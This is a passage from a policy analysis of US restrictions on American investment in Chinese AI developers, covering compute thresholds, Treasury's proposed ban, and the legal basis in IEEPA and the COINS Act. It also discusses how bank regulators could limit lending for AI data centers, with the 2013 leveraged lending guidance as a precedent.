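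A related problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The smaller model gains some of the stronger one's abilities without repeating its training. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled on one trillion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, less than half the reporting threshold. The computation used to train the stronger model does not seem to count, because it trained a different system.

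The result may be different if the startup downloads another company's large model, makes substantive changes and sells the new version. Part 850 refers to the computing power used to train the system, not the amount the startup paid for, so the original training seems to count. Two companies could therefore build on the same powerful model and end up on different sides of a threshold if one modified it and the other copied its answers.

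Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computation when it is run. With chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With Monte Carlo tree search, a program explores many possible sequences of steps and searches the promising ones further. Treasury listed both in 2024 among the techniques it might need to consider, but the final thresholds count only the computation used in training. A company with a modest model and plenty of chips to run it may therefore get better results than the training figure suggests.

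In other cases the investor can't get the compute figure. A developer may keep the size of its model secret, or may not have kept good records of its early experiments. The investor must still make a reasonable inquiry, so it should at least ask for the figure and compare the answer with other evidence. But a founder who wants the investment has a reason to understate the figure, particularly if the true one is just over 10^25.

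Timing is perhaps the most awkward problem for venture capital, because startups often raise money to train a model. Investors generally judge a company by what it is doing when they make the deal. The Hangzhou model in the example would pass 10^23 after about 450 billion tokens, only 3 percent of the way through its training. An investor who bought shares before that point might not have to report the deal on compute grounds, while one who bought them a few days later would have to.

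Treasury tried to limit this gap by warning that the rule could still cover a deal intended to evade it, such as one in which a company raises American money specifically to start a listed activity. This makes it risky for an investor to rush a purchase through the week before a planned training run. It is less clear how the warning applies to an ordinary early investor who knows that the founders hope to train a large model one day. If that investor buys more shares later, they have to check the company again because the new purchase is a separate deal.

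One commenter suggested that Treasury also base its investment ban on the computing clusters needed to train frontier models, using a cluster's maximum computing capacity and whether its network could carry more than 100 gigabits a second. An investor could apply such a test before training began. Treasury said it would consider the idea for a later update because it needed more time to work out how to avoid covering clusters built for consumer or commercial uses.

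### Updating the numbers

Part 850 requires the Treasury secretary to consult the Department of Commerce and periodically assess whether the thresholds still address the threat. The secretary can update them through public notice. In 2024, Treasury said it would probably need to do so and might adopt better measures of AI ability as they became available.

A change to a threshold could bring a company under the program even if the company does nothing differently. Treasury said it would not expect to apply such a change retroactively, so an investor would not be penalized for an earlier purchase. Any later purchase would be subject to the new threshold.

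It isn't clear whether Treasury should raise or lower the thresholds. As developers buy more computing power, ordinary commercial models cross thresholds that once caught only the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise them. But better training methods also let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower them. Both trends can happen at once. If, in a few years, a routine commercial model takes 10^26 operations to train and a specialized cyberattack model takes only 10^24, a threshold between the two would catch the commercial model and miss the cyberattack model.

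### The proposed ban on AI investments

In October 2026, Treasury proposed dropping the compute thresholds and banning investment in developers of any SI system. WilmerHale calls this significantly more restrictive than the current rules, which require only a report for many AI investments.

Treasury's term "super intelligence" is misleading because researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to the Associated Press, "super intelligence" is Trump's favored term for AI in general. Treasury's definition also covers software that is much more ordinary than the AI researchers have in mind. Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as software agents that carry out tasks for a user, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles, and drones.

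An American fund can now generally back the startup that sorts holiday photos without any duties. Part 851 would prohibit that investment if the startup developed the model itself. It would also ban investments in the maker of a surgical robot's control software, which investors can now make but have to report.

The proposed rule would probably have made the investment behind the first penalty illegal, even if it had been reported on time. Noematrix develops AI and robots, and the fund controlled by Amidi paid about $92,000 for its stake, above the proposal's $50,000 limit for exempt investments.

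Rhodium Group's reason for dropping the thresholds is that AI is moving too fast for a single benchmark, and the weaknesses of training compute support this. The U.S. Department of the Treasury cites Congress's view that the country must restrict some investments in technologies with both civilian and military uses, because they can help an adversary modernize its armed forces, expand surveillance and abuse human rights. This is a reason to limit investment in AI, but it does not explain why the limit should cover every AI developer.

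### A flat ban or better thresholds?

The best argument for a flat ban is that investors help companies, not individual models. An American fund may back a startup while its model is small, introduce it to engineers and customers, and help it raise more money. Two years later, the startup may use that help to build a much larger model or take on military work. A threshold based only on the startup's current model allows this help when it may matter most.

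Supporters of tighter rules also think money can help a rival's armed forces as much as technology can. Craig Singleton, a senior fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up militarily useful capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If this is right, it makes little sense to let investors fund a developer because its latest model falls just below a compute threshold chosen in 2024.

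A flat ban would also be harder to evade. A founder could no longer attract American money by keeping a model just under a threshold or understating its training compute. Investors would not have to estimate how many operations were used to train a model, or argue about whether to count those used to train the model it was distilled from.

Investors would still have to decide whether a company "develops" AI. Under Part 850, a company that makes minor changes to someone else's model may fall outside the program for several reasons, including that the system meets none of the triggers. If every AI system counted, whether the company fell within the program would depend much more on what it did to the model. Many software companies now build AI into their products, so investors could face this question even in deals they would not describe as AI investments. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale,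 told the Associated Press that the proposal would require more substantial compliance programs.

The strongest objection is that the ban would cover many harmless companies, which Treasury tried to avoid in 2024. At the time, Treasury could defend covering a large agricultural model because using more than 10^23 operations implied some sophistication. It could not use that defense for a small app that identifies plant diseases from photographs. It would have to argue from what the company might do later, and that argument would apply to almost any capable software company.

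Treasury would also lose information under the ban, because investors report only the deals they are allowed to make. Treasury also proposed broad bans when it added biotechnology to the program, although Rhodium Group had expected it to start with reporting requirements so that it could learn about the risks before banning much.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would make the ban interfere less with ordinary commerce, but it would also miss more of the efficient and specialized models that worried Treasury. Regular updates would keep the threshold in line with the growth of the largest models. They would not help with distillation, secret compute figures or investments made before training begins.

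Treasury could instead require investors to report stakes in all Chinese AI developers, and ban only stakes in developers that meet a narrower test, based on military use or on what their models can do. Treasury would then learn about deals that the reporting threshold misses, without banning investment in the plant app. But a report may arrive after the deal closes, when the startup already has the money and Treasury cannot make the investor sell.

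## What legal authority does the program have?

Treasury's power to forbid Americans to buy shares in Chinese companies comes from two laws. Biden started the program in 2023 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Treasury wrote Part 850 under that act. In December 2025 Congress gave the program its own statute, the COINS Act, which the proposed Part 851 would carry out.

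### The emergency powers

A president may use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, but must first declare a national emergency over it. In Executive Order 14105, Biden identified the threat as the progress of countries of concern in technologies with military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber uses. He also found that certain American investments risked making the threat worse, according to the Treasury Department.

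Two provisions of IEEPA matter most here. One allows the president to regulate or prohibit "transfers of credit or payments between, by, through, or to any banking institution" if a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest in them. The other allows the president to prohibit or void dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

When the California fund buys new shares from the Hangzhou startup, it deals in a Chinese company's property and probably pays through a bank, so both provisions apply. The power to void a dealing also lets Treasury undo a prohibited investment after it closes.

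Both provisions require a foreign interest. An American bank's loan to an American company that builds data centers usually has none, so a president could not normally use IEEPA to stop it.

An emergency declared in this way ends after a year unless the president renews it. Biden renewed this one on 6 August 2024, and the U.S. Treasury lists another renewal, under Trump, dated 6 August 2025. A president could let the emergency lapse, end it early or revoke the order without Congress's approval. Congress could also vote to end the emergency, but the president could veto that.

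According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's administration reviewed Biden's order in 2025 to see whether the controls were sufficient, and the program continued. But a venture capital fund that expects to hold its investments for ten years could not know whether the rules would survive the next election.

### The tariff ruling

Two months after Congress passed the COINS Act, the Supreme Court limited what presidents can do under IEEPA. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and had used IEEPA, a 1977 law, to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). On 20 February 2026, the Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026), and Justice Kavanaugh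 wrote a dissent that Justices Thomas and Alito joined (National Agricultural Law Center).

The law firm Paul Weiss interprets the decision as based on the difference between regulating and taxing. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Court concluded that a power to regulate does not necessarily include the power to tax.

That reasoning does not undermine the ban on investments in Chinese AI. A ban raises no revenue, and it does not depend on a broad reading of "regulate", because IEEPA also uses the word "prohibit". The act separately supports the duty to report, since it allows the president to investigate these transactions and demand records of them.

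The ruling does matter for other restrictions a president might want. The Court asked whether IEEPA granted the particular power Trump had used, and declaring an emergency did not settle that question. If Treasury replaced its ban with a 20 percent charge on investments in Chinese AI developers, the charge might deter many of the same deals. But it would look much more like a tariff, so the president would probably need Congress to approve it.

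Because the case was about tariffs, it gives little guidance on how closely an investment ban must match the threat the president declared. An investor in a harmless Chinese photo app might argue that the app has nothing to do with the emergency. The government would answer that the president may restrict a whole category of investments when officials can't reliably tell which ones are harmless. Courts usually defer to presidents on national security, so the investor would find it hard to win.

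### How Congress came to act

Some members of Congress have wanted to limit outbound investment since 2016. Their proposals failed in 2018. The Congressional Research Service traces the renewed interest partly to American investment in Chinese semiconductors and biotechnology. American companies had set up research centers, factories and joint ventures in China, some of them with the Chinese government. Some members also wanted to cover purchases of Chinese shares and bonds.

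Their bills took different approaches:

- S. 2678 would have required investors to notify the government.
- H.R. 6349 would have prohibited investments in key sectors.
- H.R. 3136 would have had officials review deals one at a time, the approach nicknamed "reverse CFIUS".
- H.R. 760 would have sanctioned particular companies.

The sharpest disagreement was over whether to restrict whole sectors or sanction named companies. Opponents of a new program argued that existing tools such as sanctions and export controls could handle the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). On this view, if officials know that a company is helping the Chinese army, they should name it and ban investment in it. Investors could then check a list instead of questioning founders about their customers and training runs, and harmless companies in the same industry could still raise American money.

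Some business groups supported the narrow design of Treasury's program but worried that if American companies had to hold back in China, foreign competitors could take their place.

Supporters of new restrictions argued that China was not following market rules because its policies encouraged or required foreign companies to hand over technology to Chinese competitors. They thought the United States needed new measures to counter these policies and preserve market-based conditions.

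Congress's main argument against relying on a list appears in the COINS Act, which refers to "countless known and unknown entities" working on strategic technologies in countries of concern. Officials can list only the companies they know about, and a two-year-old startup may have no public record of military work. By the time officials have built a case against it, its American investors may already have helped it find engineers and customers.

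A list works well for a large arms manufacturer whose business is well known, but much less well for young companies backed by venture capital.

Congress adopted both approaches in the COINS Act, which has a program that covers whole sectors and a separate power to sanction particular companies. The Act's central provision closely matches the wording of S. 5598, a bill from the previous Congress to let Treasury ban investments in a "prohibited technology." The final version extended this power to cover foreign entities that American investors control. Rhodium Group credits the House Select Committee on China with driving the legislation, which Congress passed as part of its annual defense bill.

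### What the COINS Act requires

The act is Title LXXXV of Public Law 119-60. Its main part adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which appears in sections 4581 to 4589 of title 50 of the US Code. The Congressional Research Service describes the act as the first to set up a specific program for restricting certain outbound investments.

The act left the investment rules in Part 850 unchanged when Trump signed it and called for Treasury to change them through new regulations, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains. But the act gave the program express authorization from Congress, which makes it harder to argue that a president invented the program under emergency powers meant for something else.

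#### Purpose, countries and technologies

Congress found that restricting certain investments was "necessary to prevent harm to United States national security and foreign policy interests", according to a passage reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025). The finding concerns technologies that have both civilian and military uses and that aid an adversary's armed forces, surveillance or human rights abuses. The passage does not mention losses to investors or the dangers of advanced AI in general.

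The act covers six countries: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". Because Congress tied Venezuela's inclusion to Maduro's government, the country can drop off the list without an amendment. Treasury's fact sheet on the proposed rule states that Venezuela does not currently meet the definition, according to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026).

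Congress named five areas of technology:

- Semiconductors and microelectronics.
- AI systems.
- Quantum information technologies.
- High-performance computing and supercomputing.
- Hypersonic systems, which travel at five times the speed of sound or more.

Part 850 covers only the first three.

#### Bans are optional, but reports are not

The act permits investment bans but requires reporting rules. In the enacted text archived in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury secretary "may prohibit" investments in a prohibited technology. The secretary "shall" issue rules that require investors to report deals in a notifiable technology and any deals in a prohibited technology that Treasury has chosen not to ban. The 450-day deadline, 13 March 2027, applies to these reporting rules.

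Treasury could therefore comply with the statute without banning anything. A later administration could replace every ban with a requirement to report, though it would first have to propose the change and take public comments. It could not end the reporting requirement unless Congress changed the law.

#### Exceptions and protections for investors

Many of the exceptions resemble those in Part 850. They cover publicly traded securities, small stakes in funds, buyouts of Chinese owners and certain transfers from an American parent to its subsidiary in China.

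Congress was more explicit about banks. The act's definitions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, exempt bank lending that is secondary to a covered investment, along with underwriting, payment processing, debt ratings and equity research. As under Part 850, loans that resemble ownership remain covered.

The act also exempts contracts that are secondary to an investment, except those that transfer technology or technical knowledge. An investor who adds a transfer of technical knowledge to a share purchase therefore cannot use this exemption. Treasury generally leaves technology licenses outside the current program, and the act's wording does not bring all of them in.

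Investors gained some protection. Treasury has the burden of proof when it accuses someone of making a prohibited investment. It must account in its rules for whether the investor came forward voluntarily, and it should choose the least burdensome rule that achieves its aims.

Treasury can impose civil fines up to IEEPA's limits and force the sale of prohibited investments. The new title does not itself make a willful violation a crime, but violations of Part 850 carry IEEPA's criminal penalties. Congress also attached criminal penalties to the act's separate sanctions power.

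#### Money and staff

Congress authorized $150 million a year for the first two fiscal years that begin after the act became law, which start in October 2026 and October 2027. By comparison, CFIUS, which reviews incoming investments case by case, had a budget of about $45 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). Treasury may pass some of the money to the Department of Commerce for outreach and administration.

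An authorization permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation. The figure suggests how large a program Congress had in mind, but Treasury may not receive enough money to build it.

The act also speeds up hiring. The president may appoint up to 15 people without the usual competitive process, and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce have a similar power with no stated limit. This could help Treasury recruit people who understand model training or chip design, whom it needs to judge whether an investor's account of a company is plausible.

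#### Reports to Congress

Treasury must send Congress its first annual report by June 2027. The report must list each enforcement action and investor notification from the previous year, describe trends, and assess whether the list of prohibited technologies is still right. Treasury and Commerce officials must also testify each year for five years about the security threats from American investment in countries of concern.

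The chair and the senior minority member of a relevant committee can jointly ask Treasury to assess a particular technology. Treasury must then explain whether the technology may pose an acute threat and, if so, whether it recommends a ban on investment or only a reporting requirement. Treasury doesn't have to change its rules in response, but it must give its reasons if it leaves the technology out.

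If Treasury exempts a deal from a ban on national-interest grounds, it has five business days to tell Congress and identify the interest. Congress also said Treasury should encourage allies to adopt similar controls, which would make it harder for a Chinese company to replace an American investor with a European or Japanese one.

#### Sanctions on named companies

The separate sanctions power applies only to China. The president may bar Americans from investing in a company, or buying significant amounts of its shares or debt, if it has the specified Chinese ties and knowingly has significant operations in defense or surveillance technology. Latham & Watkins notes that the president does not have to use this power.

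The president's power to sanction Chinese defense and surveillance companies could cover investments that the main program leaves out, because the power has no exception for publicly traded securities. For example, Treasury generally can't use Part 850 to stop an American from buying a Chinese surveillance company's shares on a stock exchange, but the president could do so by sanctioning the company. The power would not cover an AI developer with no significant defense or surveillance business, even if its models were very capable.

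#### The end date

The entire act expires on 18 December 2032, seven years after Trump signed it. Until then, presidents no longer need to renew an emergency each August to keep the reporting requirement in force. But Treasury issued Part 850 under the emergency order, so the program will not be based fully on the act until Treasury finishes replacing Part 850.

Congress also stated that the act does not take away the president's powers under IEEPA. A president could still declare an emergency and issue an order to go further than the statute, or to keep the program after 2032 if Congress did not extend it.

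### What Congress left to Treasury

Congress named the technologies but did not define them, leaving open how powerful a supercomputer has to be to qualify and which AI systems are dangerous enough to ban. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the act leaves the technical details of any expansion to Treasury, and that Treasury's rules will resolve inconsistencies between the act and Part 850.

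Treasury may set technical limits "as reasonably needed for national security purposes". It may also add categories of technology if they "enable the military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a country of concern. In both cases it must consult the relevant congressional committees and take public comments. The committees have no veto, so Congress would have to pass a law to block an addition they opposed.

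Under similar conditions, Treasury can also extend the program to new kinds of transaction that contribute to the same military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. It might try to use this power to cover some technology licenses or consulting contracts, but it would have to reconcile that with the act's exceptions for ordinary business.

The statute's wording gives Treasury a good argument for its proposed ban on investing in developers of any AI system. Congress put only "advanced" semiconductor technology on the list of things Treasury may prohibit, and semiconductor technology in general on the reporting list. But it put "artificial intelligence systems" on both lists. Treasury can argue that Congress knew how to limit a ban to advanced technology and chose not to do so for AI.

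An opponent could reply that the act defines notifiable technologies as those not covered by the "technical thresholds" for prohibited ones, which suggests that Congress expected Treasury to draw a technical line. A ban on every AI system would draw no such line and would leave no AI developers in the notifiable category. The opponent could also cite the instruction to choose the least burdensome rule. The text favors Treasury on balance, but Treasury might still have to show why a narrower ban would not be enough, because the act lets it define the technologies only as national security reasonably requires.

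Investors may be able to challenge the program's rules in court. Agencies that carry out emergency orders often skip public comment because rules about foreign affairs are exempt from it, although Treasury chose to take comments on Part 850. Congress made rules under the COINS Act subject to the ordinary law on rulemaking, and it cited the chapter on judicial review. An investor could therefore argue that Treasury went beyond the act's words or ignored serious objections. If a court struck down one part of the act, a separate clause would keep the rest in force.

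### How Treasury proposes to use its discretion

Treasury has already used its power to add a technology in the proposed Part 851, which would ban investments in a wide range of biotechnology that Congress had not named. According to WilmerHale, the ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make dangerous toxins or explosives, as well as those that make medicines, vaccines, biofuels and materials such as bio-cement. It would also cover brain-computer interfaces, including ones that don't require surgery. Rhodium Group also lists gene sequencing and laboratory automation, and notes that Treasury mostly set no technical limits.

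Some of these activities fit the act's test better than others. A company that uses microbes to make explosives could plainly help an army. It is harder to explain how a company developing a cancer drug enables military or surveillance capabilities, unless Treasury relies on what the company's equipment and skills could be used for later.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry group, accepts that security is a concern but thinks overly broad rules could weaken American companies. "We cannot restrict our way to success," said its president, John Crowley, as quoted in MichBio's *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*. Treasury acknowledges that the restrictions could harm security if they create public health risks or damage American businesses, and has asked whether to cover only advanced pharmaceutical technology.

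A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress would write biotechnology into the COINS Act, removing any doubt about Treasury's power to add it. The bill would also cover pharmaceutical licensing deals, which generally fall outside Treasury's proposal.

#### Which companies count as Chinese

For companies based outside China, Part 850 relies mainly on its 50 percent ownership test. The proposed Part 851 would also cover a company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. If a Chinese investor owns 20 percent of a Singapore AI startup and has a contract that lets it direct the startup's management, the startup could fall outside the ownership test today, but Part 851 would cover it.

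The act includes a direction or control test, but Treasury's proposed version seems to go further. The act refers to control by a country of concern, its government, companies based there and its political leaders. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal would also count control by an ordinary Chinese citizen or permanent resident. Treasury can point out that Congress made the definition subject to Treasury's regulations, and that Part 850 already counts ownership by Chinese citizens.

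The proposal also widens the test of where a company has its principal place of business. China would count if the company's main business activities were there, even if its formal headquarters were elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury wants to catch companies that move their headquarters abroad, such as the AI startup Manus, which relocated to Singapore. The change would also cover many Chinese biotechnology companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

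#### Lists, chips and executives

Treasury already prohibits otherwise notifiable deals with companies on certain lists, and it would add two more lists, the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. The ban would also apply if one of the target's affiliates or subsidiaries were listed. For example, an American could invest in a Chinese company that tests ordinary chips if they reported the deal, but not if an affiliate of the company were on the 1260H list. The change would matter less for AI developers, because the proposal would ban investment in them anyway.

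The semiconductor rules would expand as well. Treasury would prohibit investments involving high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips, and optical components for AI data centers. It would require reports on investments in companies that develop or produce any other chip, including companies that only assemble or test chips.

The proposal would require American executives at foreign companies to notify Treasury of any notifiable investment they knowingly direct. Currently, an American partner at a Singapore fund, for example, can approve such an investment without reporting it personally. Congress made the new requirement possible by including notifiable deals in the act's definition of directing a transaction.

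#### The $50,000 floor

The act lets Treasury exempt deals it considers too small to matter from both bans and reporting requirements, because the exception removes them from the definition of a covered transaction. The Associated Press reports that the proposed rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000, but it doesn't distinguish between bans and reporting requirements, so it is unconfirmed whether the threshold covers both.

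### Before and after the COINS Act

| Matter | Under the 2023 order | Under the COINS Act | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A threat identified by the president | National security and foreign policy aims stated by Congress | Whether a particular technology is close enough to those aims |
| Agency | Treasury, at the president's direction | Treasury, by statute | How actively a later secretary enforces the rules |
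| Duration | One year at a time, unless renewed | Until 18 December 2032 | Whether Congress extends the act |
| Funding | No separate authorization in the order | $150 million a year authorized for two years | Whether Congress appropriates the money, and what follows |
| Reports by investors | Required by the order | Required by statute | Which technologies they cover |
| Bans | Required by the order | Allowed but not required | Whether Treasury keeps, narrows or drops them |
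| Technologies | Three sectors | Five named areas | Technical definitions and additions such as biotechnology |
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Six countries | Whether Venezuela meets the definition in future |

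## What can financial stability regulators do about AI lending?

The laws behind the Outbound program do not normally apply to an American bank's loan to an American data center. Bank regulators can limit such lending under other laws, but only for financial reasons.

Regulators would start by asking how much banks have lent to data center developers, what would happen to those loans if demand for AI fell short, and who else would lose money. If the answers worried them, they could make banks hold more capital against the loans, cap lending to the industry, include an AI slump in stress tests, or publish guidance on lending standards. Developers might then pay more for credit or get less of it, which could slow data center construction.

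Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, including profits the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In a stress test, supervisors check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a bad scenario. Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to data centers, and the scenario assumes that 30 percent of the loans default and the bank recovers 60 cents of each defaulted dollar. The bank would lose $1.2 billion. If that left it with too little capital, it would have to raise more, pay smaller dividends or lend less.

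A concentration limit is blunter. If a bank has $20 billion of capital and may lend at most a quarter of that to one industry, it must stop lending to that industry at $5 billion, whatever interest rate the next borrower offers.

### What would a higher capital requirement cost?

Regulators give each type of loan a risk weight, and a bank multiplies the loan by the weight before working out how much capital it needs. Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a data center at a risk weight of 100 percent, and must hold capital equal to 10 percent of its risk-weighted loans:

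$1 billion × 100% × 10% = $100 million

If regulators raise the weight to 150 percent, the requirement becomes $150 million, so the bank needs another $50 million from shareholders for the same loan.

The effect on the loan's price depends on how much more shareholders' money costs than borrowed money. Assume that the bank previously borrowed the $50 million at 5 percent, that its shareholders expect a 12 percent return after tax, and that it pays tax at 21 percent. To give shareholders 12 percent after tax, the bank has to earn about 15.2 percent before tax. The extra cost is:

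$50 million × (15.2% − 5%) ≈ $5.1 million a year

This is about half a percentage point on a $1 billion loan. If the bank passes all of it on to the developer, a 7 percent interest rate becomes about 7.5 percent.

| Risk weight | Capital required | Approximate rise in the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | none |
| 150% | $150 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| 250% | $250 million | 1.5 percentage points |
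| 400% | $400 million | 3.1 percentage points |

The true effect could well be smaller. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders may accept a lower return. Competition may stop the bank from passing on the full cost. Large banks must also meet leverage requirements that ignore risk weights, and a bank that already holds extra capital for that reason might not need any more.

A developer that expects high profits from its data center would probably still build it if the interest rate on its loan rose from 7 to 7.5 percent. The increase matters more to a project that was barely worth building at 7 percent.

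The change could have a larger effect if the bank cannot raise new capital quickly. With $100 million of capital set aside for data centers, the bank could lend $1 billion at the old weight but only $667 million at the new one. Borrowers would have to find the other third elsewhere or go without it.

### Powers over banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is part of Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises some state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the holding companies that own banks.

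Each regulator can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", but Congress has never defined the phrase. Courts have often relied on a description that John Horne, a regulator, gave to Congress in 1966. He described such a practice as an imprudent action whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss.

The OCC and FDIC have since made the test harder to meet. Under a final rule in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 2 November 2026, a practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, be likely to cause such harm or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

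Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a data center developer whose only tenant is an AI startup, without checking whether the startup can pay the rent. The loan looks imprudent, and it could cripple a bank with $2 billion of capital. But losing the entire $1 billion would hardly affect the finances of a bank with $200 billion of capital, so supervisors would struggle to call that bank's loan unsafe or unsound on its own.

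Some commenters warned that the word "likely" would prevent the agencies from dealing with risks that are improbable but very damaging. One proposed asking what would happen under plausible stress conditions, because systemic crises arrive suddenly. The agencies kept "likely" because they thought it struck the right balance. A collapse in AI spending may be this kind of risk. A supervisor who thinks a collapse would be ruinous, but has only a 15 percent chance of happening, may not be able to show that harm is likely.

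The test also looks at one bank at a time. If fifty banks each make a moderate amount of AI loans, a slump could damage the whole system even if no single bank lent recklessly. When commenters raised systemic risk, the agencies replied that it was not the focus of this enforcement power, although safer banks would make the system stronger. They reserved the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, so a bank can't defend careless AI lending simply by pointing out that its competitors do the same.

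Supervisors can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a criticism that tells a bank to fix a problem. The agencies proposed a somewhat lower standard for these, covering harm that "could reasonably be expected" under current or foreseeable conditions. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

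The new definition does not apply when the agencies write regulations. They could therefore propose a higher risk weight for data center loans at all banks without finding that any particular bank was in danger. Writing a regulation would be slower than sending a supervisor's letter, because the agencies would have to take public comments and give reasons that could survive a challenge in court, but it is better suited to a risk that many banks share.

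### A precedent: the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

Regulators have tried before to discourage one kind of risky business loan. In March 2013, the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on leveraged lending, or lending to companies that already have a lot of debt or will once they get the loan. Private equity firms often use these loans to buy companies.

The agencies had seen rapid growth in this credit and weaker protection for lenders. Some banks had also committed to large amounts of risky lending just as investors stopped buying the loans. According to the Federal Register (2013), the agencies wanted banks to keep lending to creditworthy borrowers, but worried that a badly made loan could create wider risks once a bank pooled it with others or shared it with other institutions.

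Under the guidance, each bank was to define leveraged lending and apply the definition consistently. The guidance gave examples of common definitions, including one for borrowers whose total debt exceeded four times their annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Banks were to set limits on how much of this debt they would arrange and keep, including limits by borrower and industry. They were also to stress-test the loans they held and those they planned to sell.

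According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), the agencies also considered debt above six times earnings a concern in most industries. They considered a borrower's capacity to repay adequate if it could repay at least half its debt within five to seven years.

For example, a company that earns $200 million a year and owes $900 million has debt of 4.5 times its earnings, so a bank using the common definition would treat a loan to the company as leveraged. If a buyout raised the debt to $1.3 billion, the ratio would be 6.5, and the bank could expect questions from its supervisor.

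None of this was formally binding, but the agencies warned that a bank with a large leveraged lending business and weak controls might be found to be engaging in unsafe and unsound practices. They expected about 75 institutions to be affected, mostly very large ones, since most of these loans exceeded $50 million.

#### Where the lending went

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies issued important clarifications. The agencies published answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014, more than a year and a half after the guidance itself.

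Much of the business then moved to nonbanks, lenders that don't take deposits and don't have to follow bank supervisors' guidance. The researchers did not find that nonbanks lent more carelessly than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending.

Some of the risk could therefore return to the banks through their loans to private funds. Suppose a fund lends $1 billion to a data center, using $600 million borrowed from a bank and $400 million from its own investors. The bank is safer than if it had made the whole loan, because the fund's investors take the first $400 million of losses. But the data center still gets its $1 billion, and if the losses exceed $400 million, the bank loses money too.

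Bank supervisors may find this result acceptable, because the banks have more protection. It is much less useful to anyone who hopes tighter bank rules will slow AI. Restricting banks reduces total AI lending only if other lenders can't or won't replace them, or charge considerably more.

The precedent is an imperfect guide to AI lending. Buyout loans were a familiar product with an established market of nonbank investors. Data center projects can be far larger, and nonbanks might find it harder to replace a bank on a $20 billion loan than on a $200 million one. The 2013 measure, which compared debt with earnings, would also fit poorly because a data center under construction has no earnings. Regulators would probably have to look at the tenants' finances, the length of their leases, and how soon the chips will lose their value.

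#### How the guidance ended

The agencies had not sent the guidance to Congress because they did not consider it a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit each new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can overturn it by passing a joint resolution that becomes law. In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the act applied to the guidance.

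The agencies argued that the guidance was only a statement of policy, which created no binding standards and left supervisors free to decide each case. GAO agreed that it was a statement of policy, but concluded that it was still a rule. The act defines a rule broadly, to include an agency's statements about how it will apply law or policy in future, whether or not they are binding.

GAO objected only that the agencies had not submitted the guidance to Congress, and they never did. It did not find that the guidance was unwise or that the agencies lacked power over leveraged lending. In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee complained that examiners had continued to enforce the guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged lending guidance withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025).

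The OCC and FDIC withdrew from the guidance on 5 December 2025 (OCC and FDIC 2025). They called it overly restrictive and said it had pushed leveraged lending outside the reach of regulators, a shift that Kim and her colleagues had documented. They also cited GAO's decision and said the guidance had applied to loans it was never meant to cover, including some to financially strong companies.

Banks must still manage the risks of leveraged loans under general principles. Each bank now defines these loans for itself and sets its own limits, without the agencies' benchmark of debt at six times earnings. The Federal Reserve had not acted to rescind the interagency guidance when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* appeared.

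The OCC and FDIC promised to take public comments before issuing any new guidance on leveraged lending. If they followed the same practice for AI loans, developers and banks would have months to object, and Congress would have a chance to overturn the guidance.

### Powers beyond the banks

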